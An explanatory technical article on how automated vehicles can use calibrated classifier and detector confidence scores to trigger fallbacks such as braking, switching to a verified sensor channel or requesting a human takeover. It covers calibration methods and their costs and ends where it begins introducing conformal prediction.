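# Using classifier confidence to trigger fallback behaviour in automated vehicles

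## What it means for a vehicle to fall back on low confidence

An automated vehicle's software turns sensor measurements into steering, throttle and brake commands. Part of that software, called a classifier, assigns a camera image, or an object already separated from its background, to a class such as pedestrian, cyclist, car or road surface. It also outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the class is correct. Developers can set a threshold below which the vehicle treats the prediction as uncertain and switches from normal driving to a fallback. In a fallback, the vehicle relies more on another sensor, brakes or stops, or issues a takeover request, which is a demand that a human resume driving.

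*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that misclassifies a pedestrian as a static object. If the network's confidence is high, the error can lead to a collision, but low confidence can trigger a fallback that may prevent it. The vehicle can therefore tolerate some classification errors if the confidence attached to them is below the fallback threshold, but errors above the threshold don't trigger the fallback.

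### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps out from behind a parked van on a wet evening, 30 metres ahead of an automated car doing 50 km/h. The camera records an image, and the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, records a cloud of points. A detector marks a box in the image where something stands out from the road and the buildings, and gives the box a score for whether it contains an object. The classifier then divides a total probability of 1 among its classes, say 0.62 for pedestrian, 0.23 for cyclist and 0.15 for background, and its confidence comes from these probabilities. Many detectors do both steps in one network.

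A tracker links the box to boxes in earlier and later frames, so the system treats the woman as one object with a position and a velocity. A prediction component estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual limit of such forecasts at about 3.3 seconds, because that is how long a car at 30 metres per second takes to cover lidar's range of some 100 metres. A planner chooses a path and a speed that avoid the predicted positions, and a controller turns the plan into brake pressure.

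By then the software has usually discarded the 0.62. It commonly keeps only the top class, so the tracker receives "pedestrian" as though the probability were 1. If the detector's score falls below a separate cut-off, the software deletes the box and the planner treats the road as empty. McAllister and colleagues noted that most research did not account for uncertainty beyond the output of perception, and that classical path planning classifies space only as free or occupied. Nine years later, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) still describes most automated vehicles as operating without this information. Some loss is unavoidable because the brake needs a single command, but designers can choose how far along the chain to pass the probabilities before a component turns them into a decision.

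A single top score, say 0.55, also doesn't show which classes the classifier is confusing. *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Czarnecki, arranges classes in a hierarchy that shows why this matters. If the classifier can't tell whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the software can still use the label "vulnerable road user", and the right response is much the same for both. But if it can't tell a pedestrian from road surface, no useful common label exists and the vehicle may be about to drive into a person.

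### Noisy data and unfamiliar data

McAllister and colleagues distinguish two sources of low confidence, the observation and the model. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise or ambiguity in the data, as with an over-exposed image or a featureless wall. Epistemic uncertainty is ambiguity in the model, which arises when several models fit the training data but give different predictions for a new input. It shrinks as developers add data, so it can be used to measure how familiar a scene is.

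The uncertainty about the woman behind the van is mostly aleatoric, because the van hides half of her and rain blurs the rest. The uncertainty about a person lying in the road in good light is epistemic if the training data contained no one in that posture. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, staged such a case with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. A novelty detector flagged the person, and the car made an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the recognition model on the recorded scene. On the second run, the model recognised the person and the flag did not appear, but retraining would not have recovered detail obscured by rain on a lens.

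Which fallback can help depends on why confidence is low. A blurred image may become clear a few metres further on, or lidar may resolve the ambiguity. A second camera network trained on the same images would be little help with an unfamiliar posture, since it probably has the same gap. Inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, also make the confidence score itself doubtful, because an ordinary classifier still divides a total of 1 among the classes it has.

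### Who performs the fallback

The industry classifies vehicles on a scale from 0 to 5. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines these levels by the roles of the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle, both in driving and in the fallback. At Levels 3 to 5, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, but at Level 3 it depends on a "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry drawn from the SAE document, describes this person as qualified, able to operate the vehicle and receptive to requests to intervene. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the Level 3 user also decides whether and how to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a state of reduced crash risk. Levels 4 and 5 assume no such person, so the system must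 perform the fallback itself.

An earlier edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) counts crash avoidance as part of the system's own function from Level 3 upwards. At these levels, the system, not the human, is responsible for braking for a woman 30 metres ahead.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developers designed the system. Czarnecki's slides list two reasons for a fallback, a malfunction and an exit from the ODD, and low confidence in a single prediction is neither. A city vehicle may classify a half-hidden pedestrian with low confidence while it is still inside its ODD. A confidence threshold can therefore catch cases that a check on weather and road type misses. It cannot replace that check, because a snowstorm takes a fair-weather vehicle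 out of its ODD even if every classification has a confidence of 0.99. The slides also describe a restricted operational domain, a narrower version of the ODD that a monitor imposes during the drive so that the vehicle can continue with reduced function.

A minimal risk manoeuvre takes a vehicle to its minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists the typical behaviours as slowing, pulling over to the kerb, stopping and switching on the hazard lights, and notes that they assume less motion means less risk. That assumption suits a failing sensor but works less well when the right of way is ambiguous and human drivers rely on shared norms. The terminology is still changing. A draft amendment from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global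 rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### How much time each response needs

Vehicles often run several perception paths in parallel, each a chain of processing from a sensor to a description of the scene. The perception software can switch between these paths or change how much weight each one gets. If the path being given more weight is already running, the change can take effect in the next processing cycle, and the car need not alter its motion.

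Braking takes as long as physics requires. The stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the delay before the brakes bite and $a$ the deceleration. One sample requirement in Czarnecki's slides asks for the detection of pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most 0.5 seconds and a probability of a miss no greater than one in a billion. Assume that delay and a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a wet road. Ten metres is then enough to stop from about 28 km/h. From 50 km/h the car needs 26 metres and 3.3 seconds. The woman is 30 metres away, which leaves under 4 metres, or roughly a quarter of a second, for any hesitation in the software. A filter that waits for several low-confidence frames in a row would spend it. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws the general rule that a monitor should intervene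 before the safety margin runs out, with allowance for delays in sensing, computing and actuation.

A takeover request is the slowest response, because a person has to look up, make sense of the scene and take the controls. If that takes five seconds, the car covers 69 metres at 50 km/h and 150 metres at 108 km/h, which is beyond the lidar range McAllister and colleagues assume. Takeover requests suit conditions that build up gradually, such as the motorway about to end, clearing traffic and snowstorm given as examples in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.

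### Classifiers that are unsure when they are wrong

The idea of acting on a classifier's uncertainty appeared early in robotics. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, which extends work they published in 2013, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues call a classifier "introspective" if it is confident when right and highly uncertain when wrong. They argue that precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects the classifier finds) do not measure this property.

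Their road-sign experiment makes the case well. They trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, and all seven separated the two kinds perfectly on fresh examples. Then they presented five other kinds of sign, to which neither label applied. They measured doubt by normalised entropy,

$$H_N = -\sum_{i=1}^{c} p_i \log_c p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $c$ the number of classes. It is 0 when all the probability sits on one class and 1 when the classifier spreads it evenly. LogitBoost, a method that combines 500 simple classifiers into a single decision boundary, averaged between 0.008 and 0.059 on the unfamiliar signs. The informative vector machine, which averages over many possible boundaries, scored between 0.54 and 0.93. With two classes, an entropy of 0.02 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.998, and an entropy of 0.78 to about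 0.77. A threshold at 0.9 would have stopped many of the unfamiliar signs with the vector machine and almost none with LogitBoost, although the ordinary test scores were identical.

Grimmett and colleagues then used the probabilities to choose between stopping and going, taking whichever action had the lower expected cost. For uncertain classifications they suggested asking a human for confirmation or gathering more data, which both amount to fallbacks. The random forest, another of the seven classifiers, rarely gave probabilities far from 0.5, and at a cut-off of 0.5 it found only 60% of the pedestrians in one dataset. A vehicle that relied on it would fall back constantly. A classifier can also be confident about an unfamiliar object. The 70 km/h sign drew the most misplaced confidence, probably because it resembles the lorry sign. These were small classifiers working on hand-designed image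 features, so the figures themselves do not carry over to deep networks.

### The safety envelope

Researchers at Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation, incorporated the idea into a vehicle architecture. Henne and colleagues describe the design, which Weiss and others published in 2018. A safety envelope, or safety bag, surrounds the learned component and monitors it continuously. Each stage of perception outputs its uncertainty as a form of self-diagnosis. When the envelope detects a fault, it isolates the learned component so that the rest of the vehicle stops using its output. It then switches to a path that engineers have verified.

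This approach is attractive because a simple fallback path can be verified by conventional checks, whereas a large perception network cannot be formally proven to behave correctly, as Henne and colleagues note. The trigger is the weak point. Henne and colleagues say the supervisor works only if the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable enough, and the raw confidence of a deep network tends to be too high. Much of their work therefore compares ways of computing confidence by how many errors remain above the confidence threshold.

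Czarnecki describes the arrangement as two channels, one high-performance and one minimal, with separate monitors that can enable or cut each channel's output so that no single failure disables both. In his group's test vehicle, Autonomoose, the minimal channel contains no machine learning. It uses a lidar occupancy grid, a map of which patches of space have something in them. The grid can register a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle but cannot tell it from a rock, so the verified channel's simplicity leads to needless braking.

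Aslam and colleagues build a similar pair of paths, with a fallback that clusters lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. Their monitors do not use the confidence score. One detects disagreement between recognition models, and the other detects novelty. When they put a poster of a car on a box in the road, the camera model classified it as a truck, the lidar model assigned no vehicle class, and the mismatch triggered an emergency stop. They had not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback path. Both demonstrations ended with the car stopping, so they are better evidence for the monitors than for continuing to drive using the simpler path.

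### A gate on one score, or a planner that weighs every interpretation

The planner treats a label as fact when its confidence is above the threshold, and the fallback takes over when it is below. In 2017, McAllister and colleagues proposed a design in which perception makes no hard decisions. Every component accepts a probability distribution and passes one on, and the planner picks the action with the best expected result over all the plausible interpretations. They had in mind the fatal 2016 Tesla crash, in which perception confused a trailer's white side with bright sky. They illustrate the argument with a hypothetical example rather than an experiment. An oncoming car is about to turn across the vehicle's path, but perception misses its indicator and misjudges its lane. With hard labels, the prediction component would have no reason to expect a turn, but with probabilities it would still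 treat a turn as possible, and the planner could slow down.

A hypothetical example shows how a confidence gate differs from a planner that considers every likely class. Suppose the gate's threshold is 0.8, and the classifier gives an object at the kerb a 0.9 probability of being a post and 0.1 of being a pedestrian. The gate passes only the label "post", so the vehicle's plan ignores the possible pedestrian. A planner that keeps both possibilities, and assumes a 0.2 probability that a pedestrian would step out, calculates a 0.02 probability of someone in the vehicle's path, which is ample reason to slow down. Now suppose the classifier gives an object well ahead on the pavement a 0.55 probability of being a pedestrian and 0.45 of being a cyclist. The gate triggers a fallback, even though both possibilities may call for the same slight slowing. The designs differ because the planner considers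 how each possible class would affect the vehicle's path, while the gate considers only the classifier's confidence. Neither design reacts to the hazard if the classifier gives the true class a probability near zero.

The gate still has practical merits. It is a single comparison, engineers can test it separately, and it requires no changes to the prediction and planning software. McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that the alternative, passing on samples of possible scenes, is hard to do in real time, and they called an efficient representation an open problem. They also warned that, between 3 and 10 seconds ahead, the possible positions of other road users could cover the entire road, so a planner that minimised only collision risk would never move.

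*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) sorts later work on these obstacles into systems that pass internal perception features straight to prediction, systems that bypass error-prone steps such as tracking, and systems that pass explicit probabilities to the predictor. The last group is closest to the 2017 proposal, and Shah and colleagues, including McAllister, tested a version of it in simulation. They compared two nearly identical predictors, only one of which was built to accept class probabilities, using the same planner for both. The predictor built to accept probabilities reached an overall driving score of 0.79 over an 8-second horizon and 0.72 over 3 seconds, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for the other. These results are encouraging, but the simulator supplied no class probabilities, so the test compares a predictor trained with such information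 against one trained without it and does not show live uncertainty reaching the planner. A crude baseline that assumed constant velocity also scored 0.72 and 0.70 over the same horizons, not far behind the better predictor.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) samples a limited number of plausible scenes, computes the cost of the best plan in each, and estimates how much the vehicle would gain from resolving the uncertainty. It gives little weight to uncertainty that would not change the plan, however low the confidence.

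## How a confidence score is computed and calibrated

Both the gate and the planner depend on the classifier's probabilities, and a network can output 0.9 without being right nine times in ten. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the example of a self-driving car whose network cannot confidently predict whether an obstruction is present. They argued that the car should then rely more on its other sensors for braking. For that rule to work, the confidence has to be calibrated, which they define as

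$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. No practical classifier meets this definition exactly, so developers measure how far a classifier is from it and then try to close the gap.

### From logits to probabilities

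The last layer of a classification network produces one number for each class, called a logit. A higher logit means a better match, but logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ the number of classes. Suppose the logits are 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for background. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Pedestrian therefore gets 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and that largest probability is the confidence. Only the gaps between the logits count: 104, 101 and 100 would also give 0.94.

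The formula does not guarantee that predictions scored 0.94 are correct 94% of the time, and the usual way of training pushes the score up. Developers adjust the network's weights to reduce the negative log-likelihood, which for one image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. At 0.94 this loss is 0.066, and it can still fall even though the network already classifies the image correctly. If training doubles the logits to 8, 2 and 0, the probability rises to 0.997 and the loss drops to 0.003. A network large enough to classify almost every training image correctly can keep reducing its loss in this way without classifying any more images correctly. Its probabilities are still inflated on new images, where it does make mistakes.

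Guo and colleagues saw this pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, an older network with 5 layers, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The mismatch increased when networks were made deeper or wider, or when they used batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals between layers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the mismatch and continued to reduce it after accuracy had stopped improving. Late in training, one network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its negative log-likelihood on the same test images got worse. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved what causes miscalibration. A vehicle developer who chooses the network with the fewest errors may also be choosing the one with the least trustworthy confidence.

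Plain softmax confidence may be more reliable in small networks. Henne and colleagues were surprised by how well it performed on German traffic signs with a six-layer network, and attributed this to the network's small size.

### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, developers sort a set of test predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

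$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $M$ the number of bins and $n$ the total number of predictions. Take 1,000 predictions in three bins:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Weighted gap | Errors implied by the confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 | 30 | 60 |
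| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | 75 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1,000 | | | ECE = 0.045 | 150 | 195 |

Even with an ECE of only 0.045, the classifier makes twice as many errors above the fallback threshold as its scores imply if that threshold is 0.9. Only the 600 predictions in the first row pass, and 60 of them are wrong rather than the expected 30. Confidence exceeds accuracy by five percentage points in that row, and the same gap in the middle row increases errors by only a fifth.

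A low ECE also doesn't make the score useful. The classifier in the table is right 80.5% of the time. If it gave every image a confidence of 0.805, its ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate its errors from its correct answers.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction leaves the trained network alone and divides its logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

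$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94, as before. At $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.74. With a threshold of 0.8, the car would accept the first confidence and trigger a fallback on the second. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence.

To find $T$, developers run the trained network on labelled images that they kept out of training and record the logits. They then choose the value of $T$ that minimises either the negative log-likelihood or the ECE, as *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) describes. On the road, the correction takes one division per class. It can't change which class has the highest logit, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Guo and colleagues found this one-parameter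 method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

With two classes, temperature scaling keeps all predictions in the same order from least to most confident, so a developer could get the same fallback trigger by moving the threshold instead. For example, a threshold of 0.8 after scaling at $T = 2$ selects the same predictions as a threshold of 0.94 before it. The benefit of scaling is that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are now correct roughly 80% of the time. An engineer can therefore set the threshold from a tolerable error rate, and a planner can multiply the probability by a cost. With three or more classes, scaling can change the order, but it is not designed to rank errors below correct predictions. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling* criticises the single temperature for this reason. A value above 1 lowers the confidence of correct predictions even where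 high confidence was justified, and may still leave the confidence of wrong ones too high.

Temperature scaling can also do harm. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a drone-detection study, applied it to a detector that was already well calibrated. The fitted temperature of 0.626 sharpened the scores, and the ECE rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. The tracker's cut-off stayed at 0.3, so it used only detections scoring above that. In a one-class detector, a temperature of 0.626 lowers a score of 0.35 to 0.27, so the tracker loses a detection it would have used before scaling. A standard measure of tracking accuracy fell from 64.3 to 62.2 on colour video. A team that recalibrates a vehicle's classifier therefore has to reset every later threshold applied to its scores.

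### Averaging several networks or several passes

Temperature scaling uses a single set of logits, so it can't show whether another network trained on the same data would have made a different prediction. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles estimate this by computing several predictions and comparing them.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units each time an image passes through. Developers normally disable dropout after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times with different units switched off, and average the softmax outputs. To build a deep ensemble, they train several networks of the same design from different random starting weights, then average the networks' softmax outputs for the image.

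Suppose five passes over one image give pedestrian probabilities of 0.62, 0.60, 0.64, 0.61 and 0.63, and five passes over another give 0.95, 0.30, 0.90, 0.25 and 0.70. Both average 0.62. In the first case the probabilities are all intermediate and close together, which points to aleatoric uncertainty. In the second they vary widely, which points to epistemic uncertainty. A gate that uses only the average treats the two images alike, but software that also computes the spread can distinguish them and choose a different fallback for each.

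Dropout passes do not always produce a spread. Henne and colleagues found almost no variation between passes in VGG16, a 16-layer network, even after they added more dropout layers. They suspect that such a large network learns many redundant routes to the same answer on easy, low-resolution images. When the passes barely vary, a vehicle runs a hundred of them and gets nearly the same softmax score that a single ordinary pass would give.

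### Training the network to output its own uncertainty

Learned-confidence and evidential networks need only one forward pass because developers train them to output an uncertainty estimate along with the predicted class.

For learned confidence, developers add a second output branch that produces a number $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the loss uses a mixture of the network's prediction and the correct answer:

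$$p'_k = c\,p_k + (1-c)\,y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A low $c$ lets in more of the correct answer, so the classification loss falls, but the developers add a penalty of $-\lambda \ln c$ for it. Take $\lambda = 0.5$ and a hard image whose true class has a probability of only 0.3. With $c = 0.9$ the total loss is 1.05, and with $c = 0.5$ it is 0.78, so training pushes $c$ down. On an easy image with a probability of 0.95, the totals are 0.10 and 0.37, and training pushes $c$ up. After training there is no correct answer to mix in, and the vehicle reads $c$ as the confidence. Its scale depends on the chosen $\lambda$, so $c$ is not automatically a success rate. Henne and colleagues found that it was often low for correct predictions.

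An evidential network replaces the softmax with an output $e_k \ge 0$ for each class, which stands for the amount of evidence for that class. In the standard form,

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)$$

where $u$, the vacuity, measures how little evidence there is in total. With three classes and evidence of 27, 0 and 0, the top probability is 0.93 and the vacuity 0.10. Evidence of 9, 9 and 0 gives two classes 0.48 each and a vacuity of 0.14, so the network has plenty of evidence but it conflicts. With no evidence at all, each class gets 0.33 and the vacuity is 1. A softmax can also output a near-tie or three equal probabilities, but it has no separate number for missing evidence.

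It is less clear whether networks learn to use that number well. Henne and colleagues could not get acceptable performance from evidential networks on the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, and left those results out of their comparison. In the drone study, vacuity seemed to rank errors above correct detections very well when the researchers scored all of a model's detections together, at 0.960 and 0.972 for two versions, where 0.5 is chance. The figures dropped to 0.714 and 0.605 on isolated image crops of the detected objects, where the model had only the object itself to judge.

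### What the extra passes cost in a moving car

The pass counts below come from Henne and colleagues' experiments, in which deep ensembles ranked first overall. The times assume that each pass takes 10 milliseconds and that one processor runs the passes one after another.

| Method | Passes per image | Time | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, with or without temperature scaling | 1 | 10 ms | 0.1 m | Held-out images to fit the temperature |
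| Learned confidence | 1 | 10 ms | 0.1 m | An extra output branch and retraining |
| Evidential network | 1 | 10 ms | 0.1 m | A new output layer and retraining |
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 7 | 50 to 70 ms | 0.7 to 1.0 m | Training and storing 5 to 7 networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 to 20, with slight gains up to 100 | 100 to 200 ms, up to 1 s | 1.4 to 2.8 m, up to 14 m | A network that contains dropout layers |

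The car approaching the woman behind the van had about a quarter of a second to spare. Twenty dropout passes would use most of that time, and a hundred would take several times as long as the car had. Running the passes in parallel on extra processors shortens the delay but multiplies the hardware and power needed. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds to process each frame, so even a five-network ensemble on one processor would fall behind.

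Recent lidar work has not strengthened the case for repeated passes. *Invascal* (2026) compared calibration methods for a network that assigns a class to each part of a lidar scan. Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes was much slower than the alternatives, and its calibration gains were mixed. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of the top-class confidence and added almost no computing time. *Invascal*'s own method did better than both, but this result calls for some caution because the method's developers ran the comparison.

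### When the prediction is a box

An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a detector also predicts a box, which almost never matches the object's true box exactly. Researchers therefore count a detection as correct if the class is right and the two boxes overlap enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and typically require an IoU of at least 0.5.

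A detector's confidence therefore only has meaning relative to the chosen minimum overlap. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, tested this on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. He fitted the correction on images from Münster and Lindau and tested it on those from Frankfurt. With a minimum overlap of 0.5, the calibration error of a Mask R-CNN detector was 10.8% before correction and 2.9% after logistic calibration, a method similar to temperature scaling that can also shift the logits. With a minimum of 0.75, the same raw scores had an error of 29.6%, which fell to 4.2% after a correction fitted to the stricter standard. A planner that needs a pedestrian's position to within half a metre needs the stricter version, even if the score seems adequate for deciding that someone is there.

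Accuracy is also undefined for a detector, because an image has no fixed number of places where the detector correctly drew no box. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) uses precision instead, so of 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, 90 should match a real object. A perfectly calibrated detector can still overlook people, because a pedestrian it misses has no box or score and so isn't included in the calculation.

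### Box position and box size

Küppers and colleagues suspected that calibration varies across the image. Using three pretrained detectors and COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, they fitted corrections on 70% of the validation images and tested them on the rest, repeating the random split 20 times. They measured miscalibration with the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which compares confidence with precision after grouping boxes by position or size as well as by confidence.

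One of the detectors, R-FCN, was worse calibrated towards the edges of the image, which matters for a vehicle because a pedestrian who steps off the pavement first appears there. Adding position to the correction helped only slightly. Sorted by position, R-FCN's calibration error fell from 11.6% to 5.4% with a correction that used only the confidence, and to 5.0% with one that also used the box's position. Küppers later concluded in his thesis that the link between position and miscalibration was "not as strong as initially suggested".

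Size made a larger difference, at least for SSD, a fast single-stage detector. With detections grouped by box width and height, its calibration error was 11.4% uncorrected and 10.7% after a correction based only on confidence. Including size in the correction reduced the error to 4.7%. With detections grouped by confidence alone, the confidence-only correction left an error of just 1.3%. Küppers and colleagues warn against comparing errors computed with different bins, so the gap between 1.3% and 10.7% has no exact meaning, but it does show that a test that ignores size can miss a serious size-related calibration problem.

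In a made-up example, a detector outputs 1,000 pedestrian boxes, all with a confidence of 0.8. Of the 800 large boxes around nearby people, 680 (85%) are correct. Of the 200 small boxes around what look like distant people, 120 (60%) are correct. In total, 800 of the 1,000 boxes are correct, so calibration is perfect on average. But 80 of the small boxes are wrong, twice the 40 expected at a confidence of 0.8. Some of those boxes may enclose a post or a sign, and others may sit too far from the person to give a usable position. With a threshold of 0.75, the car treats all 200 small boxes as reliable, at the distance where it still has time to respond gently. The calibration error is zero when all the boxes are pooled, but $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.08$ when they are grouped by size.

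Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, found that calibration curves for the class "person" differ between box sizes in the CenterNet detector. In their sample, no small box had a confidence between 0.86 and 1, so a fallback threshold of 0.9 would have marked every person detected in a small box as uncertain, whatever the image quality. They also proved that a detector reaches its best expected average precision, the standard benchmark score, only when it ranks boxes by their true chance of being correct. If a score of 0.8 means an 85% chance for large boxes but 60% for small ones, ranking all boxes together by score puts some of them in the wrong order.

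One correction for this size bias split the boxes into three size groups and applied histogram binning, which replaces every score in a range with the precision observed in that range. CenterNet's average precision dropped from 40.1 to 35.7 because the method erased the differences between scores within each range. A smoothed version with equally filled bins raised it to 40.4. Across nine detectors, the largest gain on the main test set was 0.6 points. Neither of the two detectors that first propose regions and then classify them improved, and one lost 0.1 points. Several detector designs have a size bias, but developers have to test for it in their particular detector, and a crude correction can do more harm than the bias.

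### What removing duplicates does to the score

A detector usually draws many overlapping boxes around each object. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it too much. *From Black-box to White-box* (Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues, 2021) measured calibration before and after this step for the class "person" on COCO, using two pretrained detectors and ignoring boxes with confidence below 0.3.

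For Faster R-CNN, suppression cut 37,355 boxes to 4,496, and the calibration error rose from 4.6% to 9.4% at a minimum overlap of 0.6. The detector was reasonably calibrated before suppression and clearly overconfident afterwards. A simple example suggests why. Suppose nine boxes surround one real pedestrian and a tenth surrounds a litter bin, all with a confidence of 0.9. Nine of the ten match a person, so 0.9 is right. Suppression leaves one box on the pedestrian and one on the bin, so only half are correct, but both still have a score of 0.9.

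RetinaNet's raw scores, by contrast, were too low. Its developers trained it with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. After suppression, scores below 0.5 were too high and those above 0.5 were too low, and the overall error fell only from 23.1% to 20.9%. Lowering all the scores on the assumption that every detector is overconfident would have made those above 0.5 worse.

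Schwaiger and colleagues also tried calibrating the raw boxes before removing duplicates, but this left both detectors overconfident. When the team instead fitted the correction to the boxes that remained after duplicates were removed, the error fell to about 1.6% for each detector. The vehicle acts on these remaining boxes, so developers should calibrate after removing duplicates, and recalibrate if they change the settings for duplicate removal.

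### Detector calibration in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tried to build calibration into training so that no later correction is needed, but the benefit is unclear. Kuzucu and colleagues used a stricter protocol to compare Cal-DETR, a detector trained with a calibration objective, with isotonic regression, a correction fitted after training. Isotonic regression maps raw scores to observed precision using a step function that never decreases. Cal-DETR did worse, by more than 7 points of D-ECE on COCO according to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026). *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) also cites Kuzucu and colleagues' work as showing that later correction does better, provided it is well designed. It adds that detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers because their confidence also reflects the quality of the box and because background vastly outnumbers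 objects.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) report in *Query2Uncertainty* that three-dimensional detectors, which vehicles use to locate objects on the road, remain poorly calibrated. They built a test on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and averaged the results over classes so that cars didn't outweigh rarer road users. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the true centre. An error of that size can place a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb in the car's lane. A second measure therefore gives partial credit, so that a box half a metre off counts as 0.75 and one 1.5 metres off as 0.25.

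Beemelmanns and colleagues replace the single temperature with one for each object. Their method estimates how closely the detector's internal description of the object resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data, and adjusts the temperature accordingly. They report that this worked better than standard corrections for a camera detector and a lidar detector, including in changed conditions such as heavy rain or snow, where a fixed correction tends to fail.

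Confidence scores for small objects are still hard to calibrate, partly because a small position error greatly reduces the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. If a person is 6 pixels wide and 12 pixels tall, a box of the right size but 2 pixels too far to one side has an overlap of 0.5. For a person ten times as large in both directions, the same error leaves an overlap of 0.94. A calibration method that relies on overlap will therefore count many good small boxes as errors. *Correctness Metric Matters* proposes a measure that doesn't depend on scale. However, it deals with people seen from drones and describes overlap as stable for cameras on vehicles, so the problem probably affects only the most distant pedestrians in a car's view.

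An ordinary detector has no score for whether a stretch of road is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested two detectors on whether a region of the image was free of objects. For regions of size 1,000, the calibration error was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.54, and Platt scaling (logistic calibration) reduced it to 0.002. But a correction fitted at one region size didn't help at other sizes. A planner looks for free space of many shapes, so calibrated confidence in detected pedestrians doesn't provide calibrated confidence that the gap between them is clear.

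### Conformal prediction

These corrections are all meant to make a single confidence score accurate. Conformal prediction leaves that score unchanged and returns a set of classes large enough to contain the true class with a chosen probability.

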